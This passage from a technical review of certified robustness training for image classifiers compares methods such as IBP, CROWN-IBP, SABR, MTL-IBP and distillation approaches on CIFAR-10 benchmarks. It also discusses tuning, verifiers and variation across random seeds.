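EMMA improves certified accuracy in every row, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The gains are larger with 100 or 200 classes than with 10, which fits the argument about changing rivals. But EMMA also loses 2.2 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy on the datasets with 100 or 200 classes, so part of the gain may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness, which retuning the older loss could also have done.

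The comparison changes both the number of rivals in the loss and how the radius is set. Judging the radius alone requires the fixed-radius version of EMMA from the worked example. Hu and colleagues found that this version restricted the network more. To avoid underfitting, they had to weaken the data augmentation or reduce the training radius, and the network then overfitted. They report a larger gap between clean and certified accuracy and worse results overall, but give no figures.

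In 2023, a LiResNet trained with EMMA certified 35.0% of ImageNet's validation images at a radius of 36/255. These were the first deterministic certificates on that dataset. LipNeXt, trained with the same loss, later certified more. Large numbers of classes remained difficult. When Hu and colleagues trained on subsets of ImageNet at a radius of 1, going from 100 classes to all 1,000 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10%, but lowered both the clean and certified accuracy of the EMMA network by about 30%.

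## What remains of the differences under a common schedule: CTBench and later tests

Researchers who propose a new loss often also change the training schedule, tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, and compare their results with figures copied from earlier papers. A reported gain can come from the loss, the schedule, the tuning or the verifier. Mao and colleagues retrained eight methods for their benchmark, CTBench, which separates some of these causes for networks trained with interval bounds.

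### One schedule for every method

Six of the eight methods are forms of certified training: IBP with the improvements of Shi and colleagues, CROWN-IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP, TAPS and STAPS. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an adversarial attack for the rest. STAPS applies TAPS to a smaller box of inputs, like the one SABR uses. The other two are forms of adversarial training.

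The certified methods all train the same seven-layer convolutional network, with the starting weights, batch normalization and penalties of Shi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, training begins with one epoch of ordinary classification. The perturbation radius ramps up over 80 of 160 epochs at 2/255 and 120 of 240 at 8/255, and the learning rate drops only afterwards. Mao and colleagues kept this schedule and tuned each method's settings, such as the strength of a separate clean loss and of a penalty on large weights. They also fixed a bug in earlier code that changed the batch normalization statistics between the attack and the weight update. To certify an image, they try interval bounds and CROWN-IBP first, then run the exact verifier MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds.

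Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, CTBench | 8/255, published | 8/255, CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 46.29% / 33.38% | 48.25% / 32.59% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
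| TAPS | 75.09% / 61.56% | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.76% / 35.10% | 49.96% / 35.25% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 77.05% / 64.21% | 52.82% / 34.65% | 51.49% / 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% |

At 2/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP each gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy, while SABR gained 0.8 and MTL-IBP 1.2. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4. At 8/255, that lead fell from 0.5 points to 0.1, but MTL-IBP's lead in clean accuracy grew from 4.4 points to 5.8.

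The verifier accounts for part of the older methods' rise. The published IBP figure at 2/255 comes from an incomplete verifier, and the retrained IBP network certifies 54.22% of images with interval bounds alone. MN-BaB therefore contributes 1.8 of the 3.1 points. The newer losses depend on exact verification far more, as the certified accuracies at 2/255 show:

| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB |
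|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Someone who can only afford interval bounds at test time should still train with IBP.

Mao and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of tuning from that of the corrected code, because the correction made new settings possible. In their one example, IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the corrected code certified 93.18% of images with the published settings, instead of 93.10%. Tuning raised this to 93.80%, so it accounted for nearly all of the gain. The best method's lead over IBP on this benchmark fell from 0.52 points to 0.15.

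The schedule can even change which method performs best. De Palma and colleagues tested networks against attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that interval-bound losses did relatively better with longer schedules and shallower networks. Under those conditions, pure IBP training beat ten-step adversarial training at large radii.

### How SABR and MTL-IBP weaken the robust term

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced SABR in *Certified Training*. SABR first uses an attack to look for an allowed input with a high loss. It then places a small box of radius λε around that input, shifting the box inwards if necessary to keep it within the allowed range, and computes interval bounds for this box only. In the example network at ε = 0.09, the true worst-case margin is 0.02 and IBP's estimate is −0.025. With λ = 0.1, SABR's estimate is 0.0155, which is not a proved bound for the whole range because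 the small box leaves out most of the allowed inputs. Müller and colleagues prove that when a ReLU layer's inputs tend to be negative, as they are in trained networks, the average width of its output intervals grows more than proportionally with the width of its input intervals. Shrinking the box therefore tightens the bounds more than proportionally. The best λ in CTBench was 0.1 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, SABR also multiplies the width of every ReLU's output box by 0.8.

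MTL-IBP keeps the full box but weights the interval-bound loss by α and an adversarial loss by 1 − α. The best α in CTBench was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. At 2/255, the attack searches within twice the training radius, which shifts the emphasis further towards the adversarial loss. The small weight matters because the interval bounds stay very loose. The trained network at 2/255 has a positive interval-bound margin on only 0.62% of test images, so for nearly all images the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that margin is at least half its maximum.

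Both losses apply cross-entropy to every training input, including misclassified ones, without a hinge on the margin. At 2/255, a hinge in MTL-IBP's interval-bound term would make little difference, since almost no image would reach the threshold. The only hinges in the shared training setup are in the penalties of Shi and colleagues, which act on layers rather than inputs.

However, CTBench offers a reason to test skipping. At 8/255, none of the six networks certified 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, and all six certified 2,268. If the networks had failed independently, the expected numbers would be 766 and 18. Some images are evidently hard for every method, and Mao and colleagues suggest ordering the training inputs by difficulty. They did not test this or leaving the hardest inputs out of the robust term.

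### What else changes during the ramp

SABR and MTL-IBP raise ε from zero along the same kind of curve that Shi and colleagues used. The attack radius rises with ε, and so does the radius of SABR's small box, which is a fraction λ of ε. The penalties of Shi and colleagues fade to zero over the same period. The fraction λ and MTL-IBP's weight α stay constant, so neither method moves gradually from an adversarial loss to an interval-bound loss.

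For IBP and CROWN-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues restored two more transitions from the older work: the weight κ of the clean loss can fall during the ramp, and CROWN-IBP can shift from linear to interval bounds. CTBench had kept κ constant, at zero for both methods on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that dropping the κ transition was a mistake.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Most certified methods can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of single networks depends on the trade-off each researcher chose. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network of the same method beats on both measures. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs, tuning the ramp length, the training radius, the learning rate and the method's own weights together.

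The table gives one network from each front, again with clean accuracy first.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

CROWN-IBP improved most. At 2/255, its clean accuracy was 8.7 points higher than in CTBench, and its certified accuracy was 3.8 points higher. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy was 9.3 points in the original papers, 7.3 in CTBench and 3.6 in Kaulen and colleagues' tests. In the new CROWN-IBP network, the clean loss kept more than 60% of the weight until the end of training. Part of the improvement probably came instead from bounding the margin over each wrong class separately, as Kaulen and colleagues did. CTBench bounded the loss directly, which takes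 less compute.

IBP did not catch up in the same way. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is still 8.6 points below MTL-IBP's, about the same gap as in CTBench. At 8/255, all four methods are within a point of each other in certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 3.2 points above IBP's, compared with 5.8 in CTBench.

The searches tended to select long ramps on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the listed SABR networks used ramps of 104 to 108 epochs out of 160, and the MTL-IBP networks used ramps of 74 to 83. The shortest ramp that the search allowed was 10 epochs, so these results do not show whether the newer losses would work without a ramp.

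The method has two weaknesses. To save time, Kaulen and colleagues ranked networks with a quick, incomplete verifier during the searches. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this ranking correlated at only 0.33 with the ranking from exact verification, so the search may have missed better networks. They also tuned on the test images, as many researchers in this field do. When they instead held out a fifth of the training images for tuning, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overstate how well these networks generalise, though some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

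### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks still classify much better than certified ones. In CTBench, ordinary adversarial training at 2/255 reached 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under attack, compared with 78.82% and 67.69% for MTL-IBP. But MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten images for the adversarially trained network. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as the teacher for a certified one. Both methods use the same architecture for the two networks, so they need an extra training run before certified training begins.

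De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, proposed CC-Dist. It builds on CC-IBP, a relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the margins before computing the cross-entropy instead of mixing two losses:

(1 − α) · (margin under attack) + α · (interval-bound margin)

CC-Dist adds a penalty on the features, the values that enter the network's last layer. For each feature, it mixes the student's value under attack with each end of the student's interval, and penalises the larger squared distance from the mixed values to the teacher's value on the clean image. Suppose the teacher's value is 0.5, the student's value under attack is 0.4 and its interval runs from 0 to 1.2. If the ends of the interval have weight α = 0.1, the mixed interval runs from 0.36 to 0.48, and the penalty is (0.36 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.02. The full interval would give (1.2 − 0.5)² = 0.49. De Palma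 reports significantly better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, and finds that the method works only if the teacher is itself robust.

AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keeps the teacher away from the interval bounds. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · (interval-bound cross-entropy)

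where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. In a common setup, this kind of distillation certified up to 5.40 percentage points more images than distillation on features.

AD-CERT has no hinge and skips no inputs, but its first term can have similar effects. The gradient of that term with respect to each score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.7, the term raises the student's score for that class only until the student's probability reaches 0.7, and lowers it beyond that. If the teacher misclassifies an image, the term trains the student to make the same mistake, and only the interval-bound term favours the true class. The paper's analysis presents the teacher as a source of softer labels and does not test these two effects separately.

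The certified networks in the 2026 verification competition show the current level for ReLU networks, with certified accuracies of 66.04% at 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255. Since Shi et al. (2021), certified accuracy has risen by 13 points at 2/255 and by half a point at 8/255. Clean accuracy at 8/255 has risen by 8 points.

### Variation between identical runs

Mao and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds. The table gives the mean certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the standard deviation.

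| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.32% ± 0.68 | 34.99% ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 56.69% ± 0.58 | 32.49% ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 63.62% ± 0.22 | 34.97% ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 61.37% ± 0.09 | 34.89% ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 63.96% ± 0.27 | 35.32% ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.00% ± 0.37 | 35.23% ± 0.18 |

At 8/255, five of the six means lie within 0.43 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance. The main CTBench results use one fixed seed, which happened to give IBP a high result at 2/255 (55.99%). Earlier papers usually report the best of several runs. Taking the best of three raises the reported result by about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

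Le and Cao drew the harsher conclusion that most published gains are unconvincing. The standard deviation was up to 28.9 points for their MNIST networks and up to 11.8 points for networks they trained to detect frost in images of Mars. Both maximums exceed 9.85 points, the largest gain in eleven papers on certified robustness.

These networks did not receive certified training, so that comparison does not carry over to it. Le and Cao's figures suggest that the spread was so large because most images lose their certificates within a narrow range of radii. The average share of certified MNIST images fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as the test radius rose from 0.006 to 0.008. A network whose certified radii are about a seventh larger than another's can therefore certify about 30 points more images at a radius of 0.007. CTBench's certified networks varied by less than 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues,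 whose CROWN-IBP paper is among the eleven, had also repeated their training runs and found standard deviations of at most 0.9.

Le and Cao's warning against choosing the best seed applies more widely. They split their 100 test images in half and checked whether the same networks did well on both halves. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST, but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. A seed that does best on one set of images may therefore have no advantage on new ones.

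### Which gains could be noise

Kaulen and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 0.5 points and count a difference as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points. This threshold is too lenient for comparing single runs. Two runs of the same method differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time if the standard deviation is 0.5, and about a quarter of the time if it is 0.3. For chance to be an unlikely explanation, two single runs need to differ by about 1.4 points if the standard deviation is 0.5, and by about 0.8 points if it is 0.3.

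The table applies this to several gains from the earlier cases and from CTBench. Where repeated runs exist, the judgement rests on their means.

| Change | Gain | Could it be noise? |
|---|---|---|
| New loss for ℓ∞-distance nets, 8/255 | 6.8 points certified | No |
| MTL-IBP instead of IBP, 2/255 | 8.7 points certified | No |
| MTL-IBP instead of IBP, 8/255 | 0.2 points certified | Yes |
| MTL-IBP instead of IBP, 8/255 | 5.0 points clean | No |
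| MTL-IBP instead of SABR, 2/255 | 0.4 points certified | Yes |
| Batch normalization in every layer, 80-epoch ramp | 2.4 points certified | No |
| IBP initialization and both penalties, added to it | 1.4 points certified | Unlikely |
| Ramp of 10 or 20 epochs on TinyImageNet | at most 0.3 points certified | Yes |
| Radius zero for misclassified inputs in IBP training | 5.4 points clean | Unlikely |
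| CAT-RS worst-case term for confident inputs only | 0.004 in average certified radius | Yes |

Repeating runs does not reveal that a baseline is poorly tuned. Across three seeds, CROWN-IBP had a certified accuracy of 56.69% at 2/255, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Kaulen and colleagues later reached 60.94% with the same family of bounds, about seven standard deviations higher.
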